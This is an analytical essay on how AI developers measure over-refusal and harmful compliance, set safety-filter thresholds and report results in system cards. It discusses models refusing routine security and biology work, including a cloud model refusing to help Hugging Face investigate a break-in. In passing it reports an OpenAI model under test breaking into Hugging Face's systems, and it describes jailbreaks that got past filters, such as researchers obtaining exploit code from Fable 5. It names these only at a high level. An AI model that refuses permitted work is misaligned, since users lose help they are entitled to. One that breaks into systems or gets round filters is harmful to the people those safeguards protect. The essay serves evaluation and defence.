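GPT-5's reply to the fireworks request, which OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* prints alongside o3's, begins with "Sorry" and declines to give any figures. It then refers the user to fire safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offers to write a checklist of questions for suppliers or a circuit template without numbers. The same reply would probably get a different result under each of these scoring rules:

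| Scoring rule | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases, as Xue and Lu used | Refusal |
| XSTest's categories | Full refusal, because it offers only alternatives |
| FalseReject's categories | Safe partial answer |
| Yuan and colleagues' helpfulness scale | 3 out of 4 |
| OpenAI's safe completion rate | Safe, the same as a flat refusal |

The reply is less useful to a licensed technician than o3's full answer. Safe-completion training made the model safer here by making it less helpful to honest users, and under a strict standard the reply would be counted as a new wrongful refusal.

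Counting partial answers as refusals can reverse a result. Suppose an old model receives 100 harmless requests on sensitive subjects, answers 60 in full and flatly refuses 40. A new model given the same requests answers 50 in full, partially answers 45 and flatly refuses 5. The refusal rate falls from 40% to 5% if only flat refusals count, but rises to 50% if partial answers count too.

| Measure | Old model | New model |
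|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal rate, partial answers counted as help | 40% | 5% |
| Over-refusal rate, partial answers counted as refusals | 40% | 50% |
| Average helpfulness, partial answers given 3 points | 2.8 | 3.4 |

A developer could truthfully report any of these rows, so a reader needs the three counts behind them.

The same problem affects scores for harmful requests. A search for refusal phrases may count a safe, general answer as a successful attack because the answer contains no apology. Automated graders can also misapply a developer's policy. In its report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced one safety score to requests to translate text containing forbidden material. OpenAI's policies allow such translations.

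Some newer methods change only the wording of refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves unchanged which requests the model refuses, but steers the refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. This could raise a helpfulness score considerably even though the model still answers none of the requests it previously refused.

### Whether both errors can fall together

Training can reduce both harmful compliance and over-refusal if it teaches the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, or to leave out only the dangerous part of an answer.

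Lu and colleagues' smallest model is the clearest example of the first possibility. It answered more harmless prompts on four tests not used in its training, and gave more safe replies to harmful ones. Only 72% of its replies to harmful prompts had been safe at the start, so it had plenty of room to improve. The two larger models started above 90% and did not become safer. OpenAI's controlled experiment supports the second possibility for dual-use prompts, where both safety and helpfulness rose. Xue and colleagues' remedy reduced refusals but also clearly reduced safety.

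The claim that both errors can fall is therefore believable, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Both academic studies identified refusals by searching replies for certain phrases, and Lu and colleagues used the safety filter Llama Guard to judge replies to harmful prompts. OpenAI designed and ran its own comparison. Its refusal-trained models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gains may be smaller for a model that already refuses little.

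A developer trying one of these remedies should train at least two otherwise identical models, one with the remedy and one without, and compare them on harmful requests, harmless requests and general ability. At least one over-refusal test should come from a source that supplied no training examples. If the remedy uses trigger words, the test should also include harmless requests with alarming words absent from the training data, because a model that has learned to answer questions about killing a Python process may still refuse one about executing a command.

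## Setting the threshold of a safety filter

Training does not stop every harmful answer, so developers of the most capable models also put safety filters around them. Every filter blocks some harmless requests or lets some harmful ones through. A developer chooses which error is more common by setting the filter's threshold.

### How a threshold trades one error for the other

Harmful requests tend to get higher suspicion scores than harmless ones, but the scores overlap. A nurse's question about a lethal dose may score higher than a disguised request from someone planning a poisoning. No threshold will therefore block every harmful request without also blocking some harmless ones.

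Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. An invented filter that scores them from 0 to 1 might perform like this:

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Extra wrongful blocks for each extra harmful request caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 100 | – |
| 0.5 | 95 | 500 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 98 | 3,800 | 1,100 |

Tightening the threshold to catch the last few harmful requests steeply increases the number of ordinary requests blocked, because the two look much alike. Only a better filter, whose scores for harmful and ordinary requests overlap less, can both miss fewer harmful requests and block fewer ordinary ones.

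### When a block is worth its cost

To choose a threshold, the developer has to compare the two errors. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of the harm if the system answers it, and C the cost of blocking a harmless request. Answering has an expected cost of pH, and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. The developer should therefore block when

pH > (1 − p)C

which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + H).

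Suppose a wrongful block costs a user $1 in lost time. If a harmful answer would help someone commit a $1,000 fraud, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If the answer would instead help someone build a biological weapon, the resulting catastrophe might cost $10 billion. Most people who tried would fail anyway, so assume that one answer raises the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. The expected harm from answering a harmful request is then $1 million, and the developer should block any request with more than about a one in a million chance of being harmful. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the developer should answer it in the fraud case, where the expected harm is 10 cents, and block it in the weapon case, where the expected harm is $100.

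The same costs determine which threshold in the table to choose. For the fraud, the developer should accept 27 wrongful blocks, but not 1,100, to catch one more harmful request, and so should stop lowering the threshold at 0.5. For the weapon, the developer should lower it to 0.1 and probably further.

C and H both depend on what other tools people can use. If a weaker model answers the blocked request, C is only the difference between a good answer and a slightly worse one, which justifies blocking more. H is only the harm that the stronger model adds to what an attacker could do with other tools. Good alternatives make H smaller, which is a reason to block less.

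The rule is hard to apply literally to catastrophic harms, because a suspicion score of 0.1 doesn't mean a 10% chance of harm. To convert scores into probabilities, experts have to judge a sample of requests at each score and count the harmful ones. They would have to read millions of requests to confirm a probability of one in a million.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Because harmful requests are rare, most of what even an accurate filter blocks will be harmless. Suppose 100 of the same million requests are harmful, and two filters each catch 95 of them. The false-positive rates below are close to those Anthropic has published for two generations of its filters, and the other numbers are invented.

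| False-positive rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 95 | about 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |

If only 10 requests in a million were harmful and the filters caught the same proportion of them, the share of blocked requests that were harmful would drop to about 0.25% for one filter and 1.9% for the other. If a developer suspended accounts after a single block, most of the people it suspended would be innocent.

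A filter can be worth keeping even if only a low share of its blocks are correct. If a wrongful block costs $1 and a harm costs $1,000, even the worse filter prevents $95,000 of harm at a cost of $3,800.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the earlier of the two generations of filters. The researchers began with a list of permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. They call this list a constitution, but it is separate from the document that sets out how Claude should behave. A helpful-only model wrote requests and answers on both kinds of subject, and the researchers trained two filters on them. The input filter reads the request. After every token of the answer, the output filter estimates the chance that the finished answer will be harmful, and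 it stops the text if the estimate passes the threshold.

One prototype filter used a very cautious threshold. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get past it and obtain detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, for prizes of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all ten questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai.

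For the next version, the researchers set limits on false positives instead of assigning a weight to each kind of error. They then picked the thresholds that caught the most jailbreak attempts within those limits. For example, the filters could add no more than 0.5 percentage points to refusals in longer WildChat conversations and no more than 5 points on OR-Bench. This method avoids having to estimate H, but choosing the limits is still a judgement about how many wrongful blocks are worth making to prevent a harm.

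With the new filters, the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that this rise was not statistically significant. The filters may still have caused it, since a filter can only add to the refusals a model already makes. If they caused all 19, the true rate of added refusals is probably between 0.2% and 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise on questions about chemistry, the subject the filters covered.

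In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to break a system protected in this way. It held for five days before four participants got answers to all eight test questions. Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak.

### The two-stage successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that checks suspicious exchanges twice. The first check is a linear probe, which reuses numbers that the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe multiplies each number by a trained weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability of harm, which takes almost no extra computation. If the probability is above a low threshold, a separate filter that needs more computation reads the request and answer together. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the second filter at 45%.

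When the probe flags a harmless exchange, the system does a little extra computing instead of refusing. C is therefore very small at this stage, and the threshold can be very low. Anthropic tested the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, in a shadow deployment, meaning that it recorded the filter's decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%, so the second check cleared more than 99% of what the probe had flagged.

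Paid testers spent more than 1,700 hours making about 198,000 attempts to break the new system. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. On the previous generation, testers had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. The rate fell from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand attempts, but a single weakness is very little data. At the old rate, testers would find 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time.

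### Baselines for the compute and refusal figures

Anthropic has published several figures for what these filters cost to run, and they use different baselines.

| Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 23.7% | Extra cost of the 2025 filters, compared with running the model unguarded |
| 3.5% | Cost of the two-stage filters, as a share of the cost of the previous generation's filters |
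| 40 times cheaper | Two-stage filters, compared with an intermediate design that ran one large filter on all traffic |
| About 1% | Extra cost of the two-stage filters, compared with running Claude Opus 4.0 unguarded |

These figures are consistent. If the earlier filters added 23.7% to the compute needed to run a model, filters that use 3.5% as much compute would add about 0.8%, close to the 1% reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The match is approximate because the models and filters also changed between the two studies.

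The size of the drop in refusals depends on which earlier figure is used. Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but Cunningham and colleagues report that their previous-generation system refused only 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less, 0.038% and 0.036%. The 0.38% figure was measured in 2025 with different thresholds, a different constitution and a much smaller sample, which probably explains most of the gap between it and 0.073%. With a refusal rate of 0.073% in the base-rate example, 11.5% of blocked requests are truly harmful, not far below the successor's 16%.

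### Fable 5's filters

The filters in both studies covered a narrow range of dangerous subjects. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough. It was concerned about well-resourced groups and the model's growing scientific skill. In one test, the underlying model outperformed specialised software at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

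Anthropic therefore diverted most biology and chemistry requests, as well as those on cybersecurity, and reported that Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The 0.05% above is a rate per request, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If each session had ten independent requests, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.5% of requests.

Some of these blocks were deliberate false positives. Anthropic blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Widening the margin means lowering the filter's threshold. It also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks, because a request that barely gets past the filter is likely to be one of the probably harmless ones.

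Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for all users. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed the filters and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new cybersecurity filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1. The new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which is consistent with the lower scores Mercor measured after the relaunch.

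If weaker models could give attackers the same help, H was small, and the decision rule does little to justify the extra false positives. The new filter may have made more sense as a step towards getting the export controls lifted. The 99% also measures performance only on the technique the filter was trained to block, so it is weak evidence about other techniques. Anthropic says the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but Anthropic gives no figures from those tests.

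In the August retraining that cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, Anthropic first rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

The next revision came with Fable 5.1 in September. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promises about 60% fewer interventions by the cybersecurity filter per Claude Code session. Part of the drop comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though it still may not develop ways to exploit them. That change would have reduced interventions even if the filter had become no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission, still goes to an Opus model.

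By November, filtering made little difference to scores on at least one science test. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science, and attributes the gap to tasks in which Fable's filters intervened.

### Evidence that the August revision kept its protection

For each revision, Anthropic published some evidence on both protection and the effect on harmless requests, but the two kinds are rarely equally precise.

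| Revision | Effect on harmless requests | Evidence of protection |
|---|---|---|
| June, launch | Filters triggered in under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of an outside bug bounty, though UK AISI made progress towards one |
| July, cybersecurity | More false positives in coding, no figure | Over 99% of uses of one known technique blocked |
| August, biology | About 85% fewer fallbacks | A statement that the filter still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research |
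| September, cybersecurity | About 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session | No sign of a critical-severity jailbreak in internal and outside tests |

The August revision has the largest published reduction in fallbacks, but the least evidence that the filter protects against harm. Anthropic does not report how often the old or new filter misses harmful content. Outside experts commented on the new rules, but Anthropic's announcement does not mention any outside test of the retrained filter.

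Fallbacks could have dropped by 85% because the filter improved or because Anthropic let more of everything through. Both may have happened, since Anthropic's diagram of the change shows the boundary moving towards harmful content, and Anthropic also writes that the filter is better at distinguishing subtle differences.

The number of fallbacks doesn't show how much protection remains. Suppose the old filter diverted 10,000 biology requests in a week, ten of them dangerous, and the new one diverts 1,500. The reduction is 85% whether the new filter catches all ten dangerous requests or misses four.

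Anthropic has also described the 85% in two ways. In August it described a reduction in all biology-related fallbacks, and in September a reduction in how often the filter fires on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The second is more reassuring, because such questions have little to do with weapons research, but a filter could fit one description and not the other.

A large reduction with little loss of protection is plausible, since a question about a blood test is easy to distinguish from work on a weapon. Anthropic could demonstrate this by running both filters on the same held-out set of harmful requests, including disguised ones, written by experts who had not seen the training data. It could detect a rise in the miss rate from 2% to 4% with 1,000 requests. Publishing the two rates would not reveal which requests had got through. If Anthropic considered that too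 risky, CAISI could run the comparison in private and report whether protection had fallen by more than an agreed amount.

### The dispute over broad filters

Anthropic defends its broad launch filter mainly by arguing that it would otherwise have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the biology filter. Few sessions involved a fallback, and when one did, the user usually got an answer from another capable model. C was therefore low for most people, while H could be catastrophic.

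Dangerous biology can look like medicine, and a state weapons programme can present its work as ordinary research. In September, Anthropic said it had found examples in which its systems could have been used to help develop biological weapons. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that this claim met with some scepticism.

Some users lose much more from a block than the average user does. When Fable 5 launched, the security publication CSO reported on early tests by Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. The filters had sent his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Models often refused this kind of work in the student cyber defence competition.

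Bianco (2026), who writes for Cisco's security research group, Talos, argues in *The safety penalty* that such filters help attackers. In his main example, from July 2026, an OpenAI model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with fewer restrictions, but the switch delayed its response. Few other companies have the expertise to switch models during an emergency. Attackers can choose an unrestricted model from the start, so refusals slow down only the defenders.

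This argument is strongest where open models are about as good as filtered ones, because a blocked attacker then loses little, while the defender still suffers the full harm of being refused. This seems to have been the case for the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The argument is weaker for abilities that only the most advanced models have, and Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. Bianco believes that open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If he is right, developers will have to keep lowering their estimates of H and loosening their cybersecurity filters to match.

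As late as August 27, Anthropic still limited professional work in biology and chemistry to its Opus models, which excluded biologists from using its other models for their work. A wrongful block can also cost users money, because Anthropic charges for requests that its biology filter blocks before the model has written anything. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks. It does not charge for such early blocks by its cybersecurity filter, which has a higher false-positive rate.

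### Verified access

With a single threshold, a hospital's security team gets the same treatment as an anonymous account. A verified-access programme lets the developer relax the filters for people it has checked. Suppose one in 100 people who ask for a certain kind of help with software exploits means harm, and H is 1,000 times C. Then pH is 10C, and the developer should block the request. If only one in 10,000 vetted users means harm, pH is 0.1C, and the developer should answer. C is also higher for a professional who needs the answer for work, which strengthens the case for answering.

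Anthropic runs two such programmes. The Cyber Verification Program offers security teams models with reduced cybersecurity filters. The Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, relaxes only the biology filters for professional research.

Access to the strongest models came slowly. A small group of security partners could use Mythos 5 from its first day in June, and Anthropic said some biomedical researchers could join a programme within weeks. It announced its first biology participants on August 27, eleven weeks later. At the start of September, the cyber programme still offered only certain Opus and Sonnet models, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. By mid-November, five months after the launch, security teams and life scientists could both apply for Mythos 5.2.

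By default, Mythos applicants also have to accept Anthropic's 30-day storage of prompts and answers, which may be a problem for a security firm handling a client's confidential data. Some cybersecurity customers can keep existing agreements that Anthropic will store nothing. Anthropic is also introducing a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud.

Vetting makes harm less likely but can't rule it out, because an approved employee may turn malicious or someone may steal an approved account. Even basic facts about users can be hard to check. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone in June because the export controls applied to foreign nationals and the company couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time.

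Verified access therefore works well for established laboratories and security teams that can apply in advance. It does much less for students, freelancers, and researchers in countries where the programme isn't available. It also can't help a company that hasn't applied before it discovers a break-in. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their model refuses and to have another model ready for when it does. Approved teams should do this too, since relaxed filters can still block legitimate work.

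## Reading and writing a developer's safety report

Most people who depend on safety tests can't run them. A hospital choosing a model, or an official deciding whether a filter is adequate, has to rely on the developer's system card, which Google calls a model card.

### What three developers report

OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on November 17. Google updated its card for Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists three more Gemini 4 models released in November. The Google column below describes the older *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, so Google may now report some of these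 points differently. The Anthropic column describes the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card.

| | Anthropic, Opus 5.5 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measure | Harmless response rate: share of harmful requests that get no harmful help | Safe completion rate: share of responses and actions that OpenAI's policies allow | Change in safety score since Gemini 3.0 Pro |
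| Usefulness measure | Over-refusal of harmless requests | Helpfulness on legitimate requests, in a chart against safety | "Unjustified refusals" |
| Source of prompts | Anthropic's standard tests of its usage policy | Hard cases based on production traffic | Internal tests, with methods in the Gemini 3 Pro card |
| Number of prompts | Not in the summary | Not in the text on the main tests | See the Gemini 3 Pro card |
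| Judge | Not in the summary | Graders that apply OpenAI's policies | Automated |
| Filters | Off in the agent tests | Off in the main tests, on in those for users under 18 | See the Gemini 3 Pro card |
| Version tested | Opus 5.5, plus a helpful-only variant in one test | Astra, against the latest versions of older models | Gemini 3.1 Pro, against 3.0 Pro |
| Error margin | Mentioned in words for one test | 95% intervals for the fixed jailbreak tests | See the Gemini 3 Pro card |
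| What a reader still needs | Both rates as numbers, with counts | The over-refusal rate as a number, with counts | The rates themselves, not only the change |

Google publishes changes from an older model, which are the hardest results to interpret. A two-point improvement means much more if the older model failed on 3% of harmful requests than if it failed on 30%.

In its brief summary of both rates for Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests" and that its harmless response rate was slightly lower than Opus 5's, mainly because of its responses about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 handled biological weapons better than Opus 5 but surveillance and influence operations worse. An average over all these subjects could hide these changes.

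A filter's reported false positive rate also depends on how the developer defines a false positive. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". A harmless request that the filter blocks deliberately, as a safety margin, may therefore not count as one, even though the person who sent it gets no answer from Fable. The figure that matters to users is the share of harmless requests blocked for any reason.

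Anthropic again reported a change for Fable 5.2, which Help Net Security puts at about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. (These figures are consistent if three-quarters of the earlier blocks were in cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%.) TecAdmin describes the same 55% as fewer blocks "on legitimate requests", which is a stronger claim, because a drop in all blocks could include harmful requests that now get through. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones, but supporting that claim requires both filters' miss rates on the same test, as it does for the August revision of the biology filter.

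### A safety figure, line by line

Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview is useful for practice because its two main rates moved in opposite directions. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the card's appendix, lists an overall harmless response rate of 97.84% on "violative" requests, meaning those that break Anthropic's rules.

| Part of the figure | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
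|---|---|---|
| 97.84% | The judge marked 2.16% of answers harmful | How many answers there were, and how much harm the bad ones could do |
| Harmless response | The other answers gave no help that the judge considered harmful | Whether the model refused or answered safely |
| Overall | The figure is an average over many subjects | How much each subject counts |
| Single-turn | The user sent one message | What happens if the user keeps trying |
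| Violative requests | The requests break Anthropic's policy | Whether another developer would draw the line in the same place |

Opus 4.6 scored 99.27% overall, and almost all of its 1.4-point lead over Mythos Preview came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, a subject Anthropic had just added to the test. Mythos Preview failed on more than 25% of those requests, compared with fewer than 5% for Opus 4.6.

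If every request counts equally, drug requests can make up at most about 8.6% of the test, because failing on 25% of a larger share would push harmful answers above 2.16% overall. Suppose they make up 6% and the model fails on exactly a quarter of them. They then account for 1.5 of the 2.16 points, and the model fails on about 0.7% of everything else. The same model would have scored 99.3% without the new subject and 96.4% with twice as large a share of drug requests.

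The drop is still worth knowing about, since Opus 4.6 did much better on the same subject. But a reader can't tell whether Mythos Preview gave people dangerous instructions or mostly the kind of advice on safer drug use that lowered Fable 5.1's score. To settle this, the report would need to give, for each subject, the share of failed answers that independent experts consider materially helpful to someone trying to do harm.

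### An over-refusal figure, line by line

Mythos Preview refused 0.06% of the harmless requests in the same tests, compared with 0.71% for Opus 4.6 and 0.41% for Sonnet 4.6.

The 0.06% refusal rate implies that the test had at least 1,539 answers. A single refusal rounds to 0.06% only if there were between 1,539 and 1,818 answers, and more refusals would require more answers. One refusal in 1,600 answers is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.35%. Six refusals in 10,000 would lower that limit to about 0.13%. In both cases, the improvement on Opus 4.6 is probably real, provided that the answers are mostly independent and not responses to many translations of the same few requests.

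What the improvement means is less clear.

| Model | Harmful answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.73% | 0.71% |
| Mythos Preview | 2.16% | 0.06% |

Mythos Preview was more willing to answer both harmful and benign requests. Subtracting the over-refusal rate from the harmless response rate gives 98.56 points for Opus 4.6 and 97.78 for Mythos Preview, so the newer model's lower over-refusal rate is no evidence that it was better at telling the two kinds apart, and may only mean that it was more permissive.

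The over-refusal rate on harmless questions about drugs, such as a nurse's question about a maximum dose, is missing here. If Opus 4.6 refused many of these questions and Mythos Preview refused almost none, users gained useful answers along with the extra harmful ones, but if neither model refused any, users gained nothing in this subject.

The 0.06% figure also doesn't predict how often a product will refuse requests, because a filter can block many of them even when the model itself rarely refuses.

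### Scores that don't form a series

Readers may be inclined to compare figures from successive cards. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* lists the harmless response rates for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* adds the rates for Opus 4.5 and an over-refusal rate for Opus 4.1.

| Model | Harmless response rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
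| Opus 4 | 97.27% | – |
| Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | 0.13% |
| Opus 4.5 | 99.78% | 0.23% |
| Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | 0.71% |
| Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 0.06% |
| Fable 5.1, API without system prompt | 94.67% | 0% |

The rate of harmful answers in the table is 24 times as high for Fable 5.1 as for Opus 4.5, but the two rates can't be compared directly because the test changed. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added the drug requests, separated suicide and self-harm from eating disorders, and merged two categories of child safety. By the time of Fable 5.1, Anthropic described its grading as deliberately conservative.

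Some of the decline may be real, but confirming that requires comparing models on the same test. A developer can do this by running older models on the new test. Running the new model on the old test is just as useful and would show how much of a change came from the questions.

Replacing an easy test is sensible. The commentary on Opus 4.5 called the model's harmful-request test saturated at 99.78%. Models had nearly mastered OpenAI's earlier tests, so the company replaced them with its current ones, built from difficult production conversations. For Astra, it also retired two saturated tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads).

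For GPT-5.2, OpenAI filtered StrongReject, a public jailbreak test, by removing the examples that all its models had consistently handled safely. Filtering like this can lower a score a lot. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts and every older model handles the same 900 safely. A new model also handles those 900 safely but fails on 20 of the other 100. It scores 98% on the full test and 80% on the 100 prompts left after filtering.

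The model behind an old name can also change. In the Astra card, OpenAI compares Astra with the latest versions of its earlier models, whose scores may differ from those it published at launch. The GPT-5.6 card includes a similar warning about model versions. OpenAI also warns in the Astra card that scores from older cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and data change. A reader comparing the safety of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol should therefore take both figures from Astra's card.

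Comparing results between companies is even harder because their prompts, policies and judges all differ. A model with a mediocre score on cases chosen because models had failed on them may behave more safely than one with an excellent score on ordinary harmful requests.

A jailbreak score can also depend on whether the developer counts single attempts or sets of attempts. In one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI lets an automated attacker hold a conversation and adjust its approach, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all n attempts the attacker is allowed. A model that resists 99% of single attempts would resist all of 100 independent attempts only 37% of the time, so one company could publish 99% and another 37% for equally robust models.

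Capability claims have the same weakness. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine that involved a fallback model.

### Which tests shaped the model

A reader needs to know whether the developer used a test to create training data, to adjust the model or choose a version, or only to measure the finished product. OpenAI's card for Astra gives this information for some tests.

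OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks using prompts written by other models. In OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests, half of the prompts come from a held-out attacker, a model that wrote none of the training prompts. This is a good design, but separate scores for each half would make it more informative. Astra's score of 91.5% on requests for help with cyberattacks could mean 91.5% on both halves, or 99% on the familiar attacker and 84% on the new one. The second result would suggest that much of the gain is specific to the attackers used in training. The attackers in the conversation test were also held out, and OpenAI describes them as quite different from those used in training.

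The prompt injection results are weaker evidence. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also measures their resistance with GPT-Red's evaluations. The defence's success rate against attacks hidden in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The improvement may well be real, but a model trained against one attacker ought to do well on that attacker's test. Results against attackers that OpenAI does not control, such as those in the separate tests it ran with the security company Gray Swan, are more useful.

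OpenAI revised the card several times after publication. On September 9 it clarified which alignment tests it had built after training. On September 22 it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test it had run with the wrong settings, and added results for updated versions of some alignment tests. A copy of the card saved on release day contains figures that OpenAI has since corrected. Readers can find these changes in the card's dated change log, which every card should have.

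OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a change log. Thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI disclosed adjusting both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after noticing that their resistance to jailbreaks had worsened. The repair was reasonable and OpenAI deserves credit for reporting it, but it means that a safety test shaped the released models. To judge the repair, a reader needs the jailbreak score and the over-refusal rate from before and after it. The later jailbreak score should come from attacks that OpenAI didn't use in deciding on the repair.

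Results for earlier checkpoints need the same care. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi points out that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. Such a result is a cautious estimate of a worrying capability, but it is weak evidence of how often the released model refuses or misbehaves, because later training can change both. A developer may also test one configuration and assume that the result applies to another. OpenAI disclosed that it treated results for the standard setting of GPT-5 as strong proxies for gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting that uses more computation.

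thezvi also complains that Anthropic did not make clear what result would have put Mythos 5.2 over its next threshold for biological risk. The complaint applies to any test that informs a release decision. If a developer sets the pass mark after seeing the score, it can't really fail.

### What developers have reason to keep secret

Developers have good reasons to withhold parts of their tests. Published prompts get into the training data of later models, as happened with SWE-bench. A list of harmful requests that a filter misses would show attackers how to get past it, and they could use even a miss rate for each subject to decide where to start.

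Those reasons don't cover everything that cards leave out. An attacker gains nothing from learning how many prompts a test contained, how often the judge agreed with people, how many versions the developer tried, or whether the test influenced training. Publishing that information doesn't contaminate a test either.

Harmless prompts are an intermediate case. They contain nothing dangerous, but a complete list of borderline requests that a filter allows would help someone work out where the filter starts blocking. Publishing a few examples for each subject would let readers judge whether the requests are realistic without revealing the rest.

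The case for secrecy also weakens over time. Once a developer has retired a test because every model passes it, the developer loses little by publishing the harmless prompts and the less dangerous harmful ones. Until then, it can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the test file that changes if anyone alters a single prompt. An auditor who later receives the file can use the hash to confirm that it is the test the developer used.

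### What outside checks can add

Outsiders can check different things depending on the access they get.

| Question | Access an outside tester needs |
|---|---|
| How often does the product answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones? | Ordinary access, with a record of every block and fallback |
| Does the model or the filter cause the refusals? | A version without the filters |
| Did tuning raise the score? | Permission to run new, private questions, ideally on earlier checkpoints too |
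| Did the developer pick the best of many results? | A complete log of the versions and tests |
| Did a revised filter keep its protection? | Both versions of the filter and a confidential set of harmful requests |

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models. Both companies relaxed some safeguards so that the other could complete its tests. OpenAI published its findings on made-up facts, scheming and resistance to jailbreaks, among other subjects. Such an exchange removes the biggest obstacle to comparing companies, because both companies' models get the same questions and the same judge. A company may still have an advantage on a test it used while developing its own model, so the results from the rival's tests deserve more weight.

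Testing before release usually requires more access and trust. UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 beforehand. Their reputations are reassuring, but readers also need to know which version they received, whether the filters were on, how long they had, and whether Anthropic could veto what they published.

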